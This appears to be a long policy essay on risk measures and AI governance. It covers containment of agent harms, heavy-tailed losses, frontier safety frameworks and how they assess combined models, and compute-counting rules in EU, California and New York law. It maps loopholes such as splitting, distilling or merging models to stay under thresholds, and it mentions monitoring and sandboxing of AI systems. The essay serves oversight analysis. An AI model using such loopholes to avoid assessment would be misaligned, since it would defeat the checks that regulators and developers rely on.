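The influence doubles the average harm if λ is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if λ is 0.9. An assessor who examines each agent separately measures only E. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that if agents follow each other more closely under stress, their failures can coincide even when every agent runs a different model.

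### Containment in place of capital

Translation invariance, the axiom under which cash offsets risk one for one, makes sense for a bank because money can compensate for a financial loss. Nagaraj and Lee argue that it fails for harm from AI agents. Such harms have no common unit, since there is no defensible exchange rate between a leaked customer record and a breach of the law. The protections are not interchangeable either, since a company with spare human reviewers cannot use them to restore deleted data. Some harms cannot be undone by any later payment, so a reserve against them has no purpose.

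They therefore replace capital with containment, which covers measures such as human review, the ability to reverse an agent's actions, and limits on what the agent can reach. Let m list how much of each measure a company uses, let X(m) be the harm that remains, and let A be the set of acceptable outcomes. Then

ρ(X) = {m : X(m) belongs to A}.

The risk of an agent is now the set of all containment arrangements that would make it acceptable, rather than a single number. The agent is acceptable if the expected shortfall of each type of harm stays within its own limit and the chance of an irreversible catastrophe stays below a separate limit. The company looks for the cheapest arrangement that meets these conditions.

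Only some of the coherence axioms still hold after this change. Monotonicity holds because fewer arrangements are acceptable if an agent does more harm in every respect. Translation invariance fails because the first reviewers catch more than later ones. In the simulation, the value of an extra unit of review fell from $4,056 to $589 as the amount of review increased. Nagaraj and Lee also drop positive homogeneity, since doubling a deployment can more than double its risk once the reviewers are overloaded.

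That last change may reward splitting again. The entropic risk measure also lacks positive homogeneity, and under it a firm can lower its total measured risk by dividing a loss equally. Similarly, if two half-sized deployments each look easy to supervise, a company might need less containment on paper than it would for one full-sized deployment.

The main theorem about containment concerns irreversible harm. In the worked example, an agent causes an irreversible loss of at least $50,000 in about 0.59% of its sessions, and the limit on ES at the 99% level, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, is $2,500. Even if review and reversal eliminated every other loss, these catastrophes would make up about 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, and the average loss in that group would be at least about $30,000. No amount of review or reversal would therefore meet the limit. The company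 has to make the action impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to send irrevocable payments.

This conclusion assumes that reviewers never stop the irreversible action in time. If they stopped it in 95% of cases, the lower bound would fall to about $1,500, which is within the limit, so the theorem would no longer show that prevention is necessary. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this weakness and describe the paper as preliminary. None of its numbers come from a real deployment.

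Containment alone doesn't prevent splitting, because an assessor can still examine one agent at a time. Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation between failures in their simulation from 0.55 to 0.80, which makes a fleet more dangerous, but no individual session breached its limits. They conclude that a company needs limits for the whole fleet as well as for each session.

Because AI has no substitute for money, developers cannot copy one of the banking schemes, the side bets that gave affiliates infinite savings under VaR. A very safe translation model does not offset a dangerous biology model. At most, splitting leaves a developer with no requirements on any unit, which is bad enough when the risks are catastrophic.

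### Rewards for merging

Subadditivity removes the reward for splitting but can create one for merging. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?* (Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues, 2006) examines how a merger affects the shortfall, the part of a loss that a firm's capital does not cover.

In the earlier example, two independent systems may each lose 100. Under ES, separate firms need 80 of capital for each system, while a merged firm needs 103.2 for both. If one system fails, its separate firm is 20 short, but the merged firm can pay in full. If both fail, the separate firms are 40 short in total, and the merged firm is 96.8 short. The merger cuts the average shortfall from 1.6 to about 0.15 but more than doubles the worst-case shortfall.

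Dhaene and colleagues also construct an example in which merging raises the average shortfall. Two losses are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. They are independent as long as they stay below 0.9, but if one is above 0.9, the other is equal to it. With ES at the 85% level, the separate requirements add up to 1.85 and the merged requirement is 1.8. The merger raises the average shortfall from 0.0056 to 0.01. The merged requirement is lower because of diversification, but the diversification disappears when the losses are largest.

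A supervisor who keeps subadditivity and also requires that no merger ever increase the shortfall can never give a discount for losses that might both exceed their capital at once. In an outcome where both losses, X and Y, exceed their separate capital, the separate firms are short by X + Y − ρ(X) − ρ(Y), and the merged firm is short by at least X + Y − ρ(X + Y). For the merger not to increase the shortfall, ρ(X + Y) must be at least ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Under subadditivity it can be at most that, so the two must be equal.

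Dhaene and colleagues show that if a merged firm keeps all the capital of its parts, merging doesn't increase the total shortfall in any outcome, because a surplus in one part can cover a deficit in the other. Some discount on capital is therefore reasonable, and they don't reject subadditivity. If the losses follow a joint normal distribution, or a similar one, a merger never raises the average shortfall when capital is set by ES.

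For other losses, they propose a test that adds the average shortfall to the cost of holding capital. If capital costs 15% in the example above, the total is 0.283 for the separate firms and 0.280 for the merged firm, so the merger passes even though the shortfall has increased. ES always passes this test if the confidence level is high enough for the cost of capital. That is reassuring only if savings on capital should count against larger losses for customers, and it is hard to see why they should in a catastrophe.

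Dhaene and colleagues separately mention the danger of contagion. Suppose two banks each have 8 of capital, and the first loses 12. Alone it would fail, but if the banks have merged, their joint capital of 16 absorbs the loss. If it loses 20, however, the merged bank fails, and the second bank's lenders suffer from a loss that would not otherwise have reached them. A subadditive measure can reflect the benefit of merging in the first case, but not the exposure of extra people in the second. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps two dangerous models behind one set of defences may make those defences stronger, but a single break-in could then expose both models.

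Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, object to a different axiom, positive homogeneity. They consider traders with limited liability, who keep their profits but can lose no more than their jobs and reputations. Suppose the market offers a portfolio that costs nothing, might make a profit, and has a measured risk of zero because its gains offset its losses. Under positive homogeneity, a thousand copies also have a measured risk of zero, so a risk limit never stops the trader from buying more. Armstrong and Brigo found such portfolios under ES in some realistic models of options on American shares, though the result depended heavily on the model.

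They recommend convex measures that are not positively homogeneous, so that risk can grow faster than the size of a position. But such measures can reward splitting a position into equal parts, as the entropic measure does. A supervisor who uses one to stop a unit from growing without limit may therefore encourage the firm to create more units.

A subadditive measure never rewards splitting. One that never rewards merging satisfies the reverse inequality, ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). A measure that is neutral between them must satisfy both, so it has to be additive:

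ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

If it also satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance, it must be a weighted average of the losses in different outcomes, with the same weights for every firm. When the weights are the probabilities of the outcomes, this is the ordinary average loss. That measure treats a 4% chance of losing 100 the same as a certain loss of 4, so it is poorly suited to regulating disasters. A supervisor could give more weight to disaster scenarios, but would have to fix the weights in advance, regardless of how each firm arranged its risks.

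Training compute is additive, so a developer can't change the total by dividing the same operations differently. But somebody still has to add up the parts, and applying a separate threshold to each part rewards splitting again.

A neutral measure can also be inaccurate. If two systems have a positive joint term, an additive measure leaves it out. An accurate measure would give the pair a higher value than the sum of its parts, which would give developers a reason to present the systems separately. An assessor then cannot rely on the measure alone to remove that incentive, and has to decide independently which systems belong together.

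### Losses with no finite average

Expected shortfall is an average over the worst outcomes, and for some kinds of loss that average is infinite. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which

P(X > x) = 1 / x^α for x ≥ 1.

A lower tail index, α, makes extreme losses more likely. If α is 1, a loss has a one in ten chance of exceeding 10 and a one in a thousand chance of exceeding 1,000. Losses between 10 and 100 then add as much to the average as losses between 1 and 10, losses between 100 and 1,000 add the same amount, and so on without end. The average is therefore infinite, as it is for any α below 1.

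VaR still works in a limited sense. For α = 1, the 95% VaR is 20, because the chance of a larger loss is one in twenty. The formula for ES, however, becomes

ES(X) = (1 / 0.05) × ∫ (1/γ) dγ, with γ running from 0 to 0.05,

and this integral is infinite. ES remains subadditive, but only because infinity is no greater than infinity plus infinity. It gives one such system the same value as ten, and every one of them fails any finite limit. As Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point out, all convex risk measures have this defect.

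Diversification also stops working. Investors normally reduce risk by holding small shares of many independent risks instead of the whole of one. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) prove in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that this increases risk when the losses are independent and Pareto-distributed with infinite means. Half of each of two such losses is more likely than the whole of one to exceed any given level above the smallest possible loss.

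For two independent losses with α = 1, the chance that their sum exceeds s can be calculated exactly:

P(X + Y > s) = 2/s + 2 ln(s − 1)/s².

Each loss has a 95% VaR of 20, so the separate VaRs add up to 40. But the two losses together exceed 40 with probability 5.46%, and the VaR of the pair is about 43.5. A firm that measures the two separately therefore needs less capital than one that measures them together. Earlier examples depended on a convenient choice of probabilities, such as a 4% chance of loss under a 95% rule, but here measuring the losses separately gives a lower total VaR at every confidence level.

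The reward for splitting grows as α gets smaller. An extreme total nearly always comes from one enormous loss, so the chance that n losses together exceed a high level x is about n / x^α. Far enough into the tail, the VaR of the whole is therefore about n^(1/α − 1) times the sum of the separate VaRs. With ten systems and α = 0.65, the ratio is about 3.5.

VaR can make systems that fail together look safer than systems that fail independently. If two losses with α = 1 are always equal, their joint VaR is 40, compared with 43.5 if they are independent. But in the table of ES values above, common failures were much worse than independent ones.

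Ibragimov had earlier proved related results for stable distributions, another family that includes very heavy tails. Chen and Wang explain that, for positive losses with infinite means, Ibragimov also found that more diversification makes large totals more likely. For symmetric distributions, in which gains are as likely as losses, diversification makes both large gains and large losses more likely. Chen, Embrechts and Wang consider Pareto distributions a better model of extreme losses because Pareto losses are never negative. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance (2025)* describes later work that extends Chen, Embrechts and Wang's result to some losses that depend on each other or have different distributions.

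Chen and Wang collect published estimates of such heavy tails, with α between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and nuclear accidents, and below 1 for deaths in pandemics. These estimates make an infinite-mean model plausible for some of the harms that AI thresholds are supposed to prevent, but they can't establish that the model is right, because AI has no comparable record of catastrophes from which to estimate α.

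One objection to infinite-mean models is that real losses are limited by the amount of money and the number of people in the world. Chen and Wang reply that these models can still fit observed losses better, and that adding an upper limit can make results vary or mislead. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) also cites a proof by Ibragimov and Walden that diversification can make a portfolio riskier even when losses are bounded, if the upper limit is high enough.

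An upper limit does make ES finite, but the answer then depends on the limit. If M is the largest possible loss and α is 1, the 95% ES is

20 × (1 + ln(0.05 × M)).

The expected shortfall is about 236 if the maximum loss is one million and about 375 if it is one billion, while the VaR is 20 in both cases. Two assessors who agree on every recorded loss could still disagree about whether a system exceeds a threshold of 300, because they assume different maximum losses.

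## What company capability thresholds assess

Testing two AI systems separately cannot reveal a danger that arises only when someone uses them together. Whether anyone tests the pair against capability thresholds depends largely on rules that AI companies write for themselves. Each company publishes these rules in a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The framework's wording determines what the company assesses, whether that includes models it uses only internally, and what triggers a new assessment.

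### The units in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four capability thresholds, which don't all use the same unit of assessment. Two concern AI systems that help people make chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns misalignment, the danger that an AI system acts on goals its developers did not intend. This threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could meet it at one company but not at another that gives it less access.

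The remaining threshold concerns automated AI research, and Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is for "our models" to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Because the wording is plural, several models with different strengths might meet the threshold together even if none could alone. Published scores rate one model at a time, so they don't measure what several could do together. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

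The other way is for the pace of AI progress to double. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain in total. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so at double the pace that gain would take one year. A company can't lower this figure by spreading its work over more models, because it describes progress in AI capabilities as a whole.

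Anthropic's threshold counts a doubling in the pace of progress only if automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. Since July 2026 it has also excluded cases where AI merely makes up for a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, and AI tools bring it back to normal, AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue at the same pace rather than accelerate.

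Small differences in these judgements can decide the result. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

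Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the threshold also exposed a gap in the policy. Some duties, including one form of compulsory outside review, apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had judged that the company met the threshold but its newest released model did not. The policy has no rule for which model, if any, counts as highly capable when the company meets the threshold through its pace. Zinner notes that Anthropic was still evaluating the implications.

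Other measures at this threshold apply to the whole company, so they avoid the problem. For example, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. Those logs would cover the work regardless of which model did it.

### When an assessment starts

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the risks from the company's models and actions as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every publicly available model, as well as any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, these internal models include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The ability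 to help with weapons is not a ground for including an internal model, even though employees might be able to use the model with fewer restrictions than customers.

Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it decides that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models do. It has 30 days after that decision to publish the analysis, but the policy sets no deadline for the decision.

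Comparing a new model with those already analysed gives some protection against capability increasing in small steps. If a company releases five models in a row, each 10% more capable than the last, the fifth is 61% more capable than the model before the series. If that earlier model was the last one with a public analysis, the whole 61% counts. But a specialised model that is no more capable overall than its predecessors, yet supplies something they lack, may not trigger a new assessment, even though the models together can now do more.

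Anthropic's 2024 policy relied more on numbers. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. A developer can aim just below a fourfold increase more easily than just below the current policy's "significantly more capable", but the current wording lets the company decide what is significant.

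Internal use has become a large part of what these rules need to cover. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for engineering work, including writing software and producing training data. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company had no plans to release it. A rule that began only at release would not have applied to Model 2. In late November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. For any model that stays inside the company, only the rules on internal use can require a published analysis.

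### Reports on several models

Anthropic's policy doesn't require its Risk Reports to assess what its models can do together, although the company described the reports in February 2026 as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy requires test results and safeguards "for each in-scope model", an analysis of each threat, and an overall risk assessment. All these requirements apply to each model separately, but Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group to avoid repetition if it justifies the grouping. "Overall" therefore seems to mean across threats rather than across models, though Anthropic could choose to assess the models jointly.

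A group analysis can save work by concentrating on the most capable model. METR describes the February report's argument on automated research as one about catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". If Opus 4.6 is at least as capable as the others in every relevant way and still cannot automate research, none of the others can do it alone either. In the notation of the previous section, the danger from each weaker model m satisfies

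h({m}) ≤ h({Opus 4.6}).

This says nothing about h({m, Opus 4.6}), the danger from using both.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how the inference can also fail for single models. Its misalignment chapter concentrates on Mythos 5 and Model 2 and covers all other models in about one page. Anthropic considered Model 2 slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, but weaker in some areas. Neither model's capabilities therefore set an upper limit on the other's, which is a good reason to examine both. Two models with different strengths are also the most likely to make up for each other's weaknesses.

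Some of the safeguards in that chain apply to the models as a group. Anthropic monitors internal use, reviews proposed code changes, and runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). These safeguards limit what can happen inside the company whichever model is running. But they don't measure what the models could do together without them, and a capability threshold depends on that measurement.

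The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a simpler case because both products use the same underlying model, so covering them in one document loses little information. Covering two differently trained models together would require much more evidence to justify. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model it had released.

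Outside reviewers might not examine the combination either. Anthropic may divide a Risk Report among several reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one of them sees each section. METR's November review of the August report covered the section on automated research. A biology expert and a misalignment expert might each approve their own section without being asked about a danger that involves both fields.

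METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Assessing a company's agents together can account for their shared access and safeguards, which a test of one model in isolation would leave out. Such an assessment depends heavily on what the company lets the assessor see and publish. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

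### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the deployment as its main unit of assessment. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, including significant ones that OpenAI uses only internally. An agentic system is a model, or possibly several, connected to tools for carrying out tasks. A major change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the model), can also require a new assessment. A developer therefore can't avoid this framework by leaving the model unchanged and giving it more powerful tools.

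OpenAI's wording is better suited to combinations of models than Anthropic's wording on Risk Reports because it refers to systems. If OpenAI builds a product in which three models share a task, the product is one system and OpenAI can test it as one. It is less clear how the wording applies if OpenAI sells the three models separately and a customer connects them. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which bases decisions on the risk left after safeguards, could in principle cover such use, but only if the assessors consider it when they estimate that risk.

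Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3, from September 2025, provides for regular tests of the company's most powerful models. Testers try to give each model suitable scaffolding (software and tools that help it work on longer tasks) so that the results reflect what people could build with it. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews for the AI research thresholds to cover large-scale internal deployments.

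| Framework | Main unit | Internal use | What starts an assessment | Treatment of several models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Each model in a Risk Report; the company's pace for one research threshold | Counts if risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly higher than before | A regular report, or a significant increase in capability or risk | May analyse similar models together; no requirement to test combinations |
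| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | A deployment, including a model with tools | Counts for significant agentic systems | A new frontier model, a much stronger system or a major change in deployment | Can test several models as one system; unclear for models that customers connect |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025) | A model with suitable scaffolding | Counts for large-scale deployments at research thresholds | Regular tests of the most powerful models | Tests a model with its tools; unclear for combinations with other models |

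Testing a model with tools is much better than testing the bare model, because tools add abilities that the bare model lacks. But scaffolding usually means software around one model. A second model with different knowledge could be the most useful tool, and testers have to choose which models to include. They can't try every model on the market, or any that competitors release after the tests.

### Two models that give the same help

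Marginal risk is the extra danger that a model adds to what is already available. If a model a exists and a developer releases a model b, the marginal risk of b is

h({a, b}) − h({a}) = h({b}) + J(a, b),

where J is the joint term from the previous section. A correct measurement of marginal risk therefore includes the effects of using the models together, which a test of b alone cannot do.

Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% without AI. Either model A or model B alone would raise it to 3%, and because they give the same help, it stays at 3% when both are available. Company A can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would not lower the risk, because attackers would use B, and company B can say the same about A. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, although together they add two percentage points.

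The result depends on how much the models overlap. The table gives the added yearly risk, in percentage points, for the same example and two others.

| Help from the models | A alone | B alone | Both | Marginal risk of A, given B | Marginal risk of B, given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Each supplies what the other lacks | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

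With a limit of one point per model, both models in the first row would pass tests of marginal risk but fail separate tests. The results are reversed in the last row, so neither method is safer in every case.

Measuring marginal risk in order of release removes the paradox. In the first row, A is responsible for two points because it came first, and B for none. In the last row, A is responsible for none and B for two. The amounts always add up to the total. But this rewards companies for waiting, because whoever releases the second copy of a dangerous capability is held responsible for none of the risk. The total can also rise in small steps. If each release may add at most half a point to what is already available, ten releases can add five points without any company exceeding its limit.

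A company may not test the two models together. It might instead find that B scores no higher than A and conclude that B adds nothing. That conclusion assumes complete overlap, as in the first row. Comparing scores would give the same result for the models in the last row, where B makes the attack possible.

A fixed baseline avoids the problem of identical models by leaving recent AI out of the comparison. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model lets a team do what would otherwise require a rare specialist, and its example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Under either baseline, A and B would each measure two points however many similar models already existed. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons requires "significant"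 help but has no baseline date, so assessors have to decide whether today's other models count as already available.

### Clauses about competitors

Even with a fixed baseline, a company may still consider marginal risk when it decides what to do about a model that has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy lets it justify going ahead partly by comparing its own risks with those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Much of this justification depends on which risks count as unavoidable. In the example of two identical models, each company treats the danger from the other's model as unavoidable, although they could avoid it if both withdrew their models or added strong safeguards.

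Anthropic considers competitors because the total danger depends on all developers. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't.

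If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the policy requires it to explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own marginal contribution is small. These requirements make the company's reasoning visible but don't limit the total risk.

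Anthropic also commits to delaying development and deployment if necessary in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then match or exceed their overall protection.

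When two companies adopt these commitments and develop highly capable models at the same time, the commitments can support high standards or permit low ones, depending on the companies' existing safeguards and how well they can check each other's. If both have strong safeguards and can prove it to each other, both must keep their protection high. If neither has strong safeguards, the commitments don't require either to delay, because neither is in the lead and neither faces a competitor with strong safeguards.

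A company may act even when it hasn't committed to doing so. Anthropic's policy leaves it free to pause in other circumstances, and its November pause on general releases shows that it is willing to hold models back. But a voluntary pause protects less against splitting than an automatic rule, because outsiders can't count on the company to repeat it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a narrower clause. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Two companies with this clause could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other, because each would have to stay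 more protective than the other. But both could still lower their safeguards almost to the level of a third company that had no such rule.

For a similar reason, Google DeepMind treats some safeguards as recommendations for the industry and says that its own adoption may depend on what other companies do. These safeguards have much less social value if only one company uses them. For example, protecting one company's model weights from theft achieves little if a thief can get an equally capable model from a less secure company.

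This argument is strongest when models are perfect substitutes, which they rarely are. A second source of dangerous help can reach more people, or remain available after the first company improves its safeguards. It also makes later action harder, because a regulator can expect little benefit from acting against only one of two companies that offer the same capability, even though acting against both would remove the danger.

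### General capability across a group of agents

Competitor clauses compare one company's models with another's, but they don't cover what people might build by connecting those models. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first appear in this way. AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Safety research has mostly assumed that it will be a single system. Tomašev and colleagues instead consider "patchwork AGI", in which a group of agents reaches general capability although no single member does.

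They first point out that agents differ in skills, tools and access to data. One agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures and a third run the calculations, while a fourth assigns the work and writes the report. Together, the agents can complete a financial analysis that none of them could complete alone. As agents get better at finding each other and delegating work, such groups may keep becoming able to do more kinds of tasks without any new model.

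According to the economic part of the argument, people would build these groups even if they had no wish to avoid a threshold. The most capable general model is often too expensive for a routine task, so businesses have a reason to use cheaper specialised agents and call on stronger ones only when necessary. This demand encourages developers to build more specialised agents, along with the standards and markets that let the agents work together.

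If this is right, a threshold on individual models could fail even if every developer tests honestly, because no single model would cross it and no developer would own the group that did. It might also be hard to tell when the group crossed the threshold, because a group can gain an ability when someone adds a member or improves how it assigns tasks. Neither event is a model release, so the usual trigger for an assessment would not apply.

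This is more likely if coordination costs less than building a more general model. Agents lose time and information when they pass work to each other, and one agent's mistake can spoil the work of the rest. A single model that can do every step avoids those losses. If general models become cheap quickly enough, they could cross the relevant thresholds before a patchwork of agents does, and testing individual models would catch them. Even then, a group of such models might reach a higher threshold before any single model does.

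The hypothesis is about general capability, whereas most company thresholds concern particular dangers. A group of agents needs much less to cross one of these thresholds, because it may lack only one skill for a dangerous task, and a single additional agent could supply it. Tomašev and colleagues propose overseeing the markets in which agents work together, in addition to testing each agent, so the group itself would also be assessed.

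## How laws and chip rules count computing power

Unlike the capabilities of two AI models, the operations used to train them can be added together. A law based on training compute can therefore address splitting directly if it has a good aggregation rule, which determines what to count together before applying the threshold. The European Union, California and New York have written such rules for models, and the United States has faced the same problem in its export controls on chips. The laws on models differ most in how they treat a new model built from existing ones.

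### Three counting rules

The AI Act sets the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but most of the details of how to count computing power are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

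The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has a limit ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. New York adopted the same definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft bill in the US Senate would override all of these state laws if it passed (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

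| Does the count include it? | EU (more than 10^25) | California (more than 10^26) | New York, from 2027 (more than 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, under the general rule | Yes, by name | Yes, by name |
| Synthetic data (training data made by AI) | Yes if private, no if public | No wording on it | No wording on it |
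| Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) | The new model's training and any private outputs, but not the older model's training | No wording on it | No wording on it since the amendment |
| Merged models | Yes, the training of every part | Unclear | Unclear |
| Affiliated companies | No special rule, but includes work done on the provider's behalf | Only their revenue | Only their revenue, but a group "acting in concert" can be one developer |

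The European rules for counting compute are the most detailed. Their general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with AI and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety tests don't count, and neither do failed experiments that only teach the staff something. The general rule also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, but not the training of any separate model that does the scoring.

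For some large language models of the "dense" type, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. A dense model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider's estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model that really took 10.4 × 10^24 and was over the limit.

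California's rule counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". This works well against splitting training into stages. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. But the rule is written for models built from a single earlier model, and it is hard to apply to a model made by combining two.

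### A third model made from two

Suppose a developer trains two models, A and B, with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each, then uses both to make a third, C. In the EU, A and B are each at six times the limit, so the law presumes that they pose systemic risk. In California and New York, both are below the limit, so neither state's law applies to them. The status of C depends on how the developer makes it.

One method is to merge the models' weights, for example by averaging them, which takes almost no compute. The EU counts the compute used to train both models, so the merged model, C, has 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and is over the limit.

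A court could reasonably read the American laws in two ways. If merging is a material modification of A, and the compute for that modification includes training B, C's total is also 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the laws apply. If only the operations performed on A count, the total is barely more than 6 × 10^25 and the laws don't apply. The second reading is closer to the wording, since the developer did not modify A by training B. But C could not exist without both training runs, so the first reading is closer to the laws' purpose, and SB 53 calls for a liberal interpretation that serves its purposes.

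The developer could instead distil A and B into a new, smaller model, C. Suppose A and B use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training text, and training C on that text takes another 5 × 10^24. The European count for C is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the limit, because it excludes the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train A and B.

C might still fall under the European rules as a later version of A or B. The European Commission treats all further development by the same provider as part of the original model's life, and it cites distillation and merging as reasons it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If C counts as a later version, it would share its parents' status regardless of its own compute count. But the exemption for the parents' compute would then achieve little for a developer that distils its own models, which suggests that the Commission had separate models in mind.

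Under the American laws, the distilled C has at most 7 × 10^24 operations unless the parents' training counts, and the wording gives little support for counting it. New York's original RAISE Act also applied to models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment removed that rule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The rule would not have covered C, because neither A nor B is a frontier model in New York. Its removal matters for a developer that distils a model above the limit, which can now release the smaller copy without that copy being a frontier model.

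| Model | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Over the limit, at 6 × 10^25 each | Below the limit |
| C, by merging A and B | Over, at 1.2 × 10^26 | Over if B's training counts; otherwise below |
| C, by distilling A and B into a new model | Below, at 7 × 10^24, unless it counts as a later version of A or B | Almost certainly below |
| C, by training A on B's outputs with another 5 × 10^25 | Over, at 1.1 × 10^26 or slightly more | Over, at 1.1 × 10^26 |

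Whether the laws apply depends on how the developer makes C. In the last row, it again uses both models, but this time it fine-tunes A, and all three laws clearly apply. Only experiments can establish which method produces the most capable model. A cap on a company's total research compute would cover A, B and C together, but none of the three laws has one.

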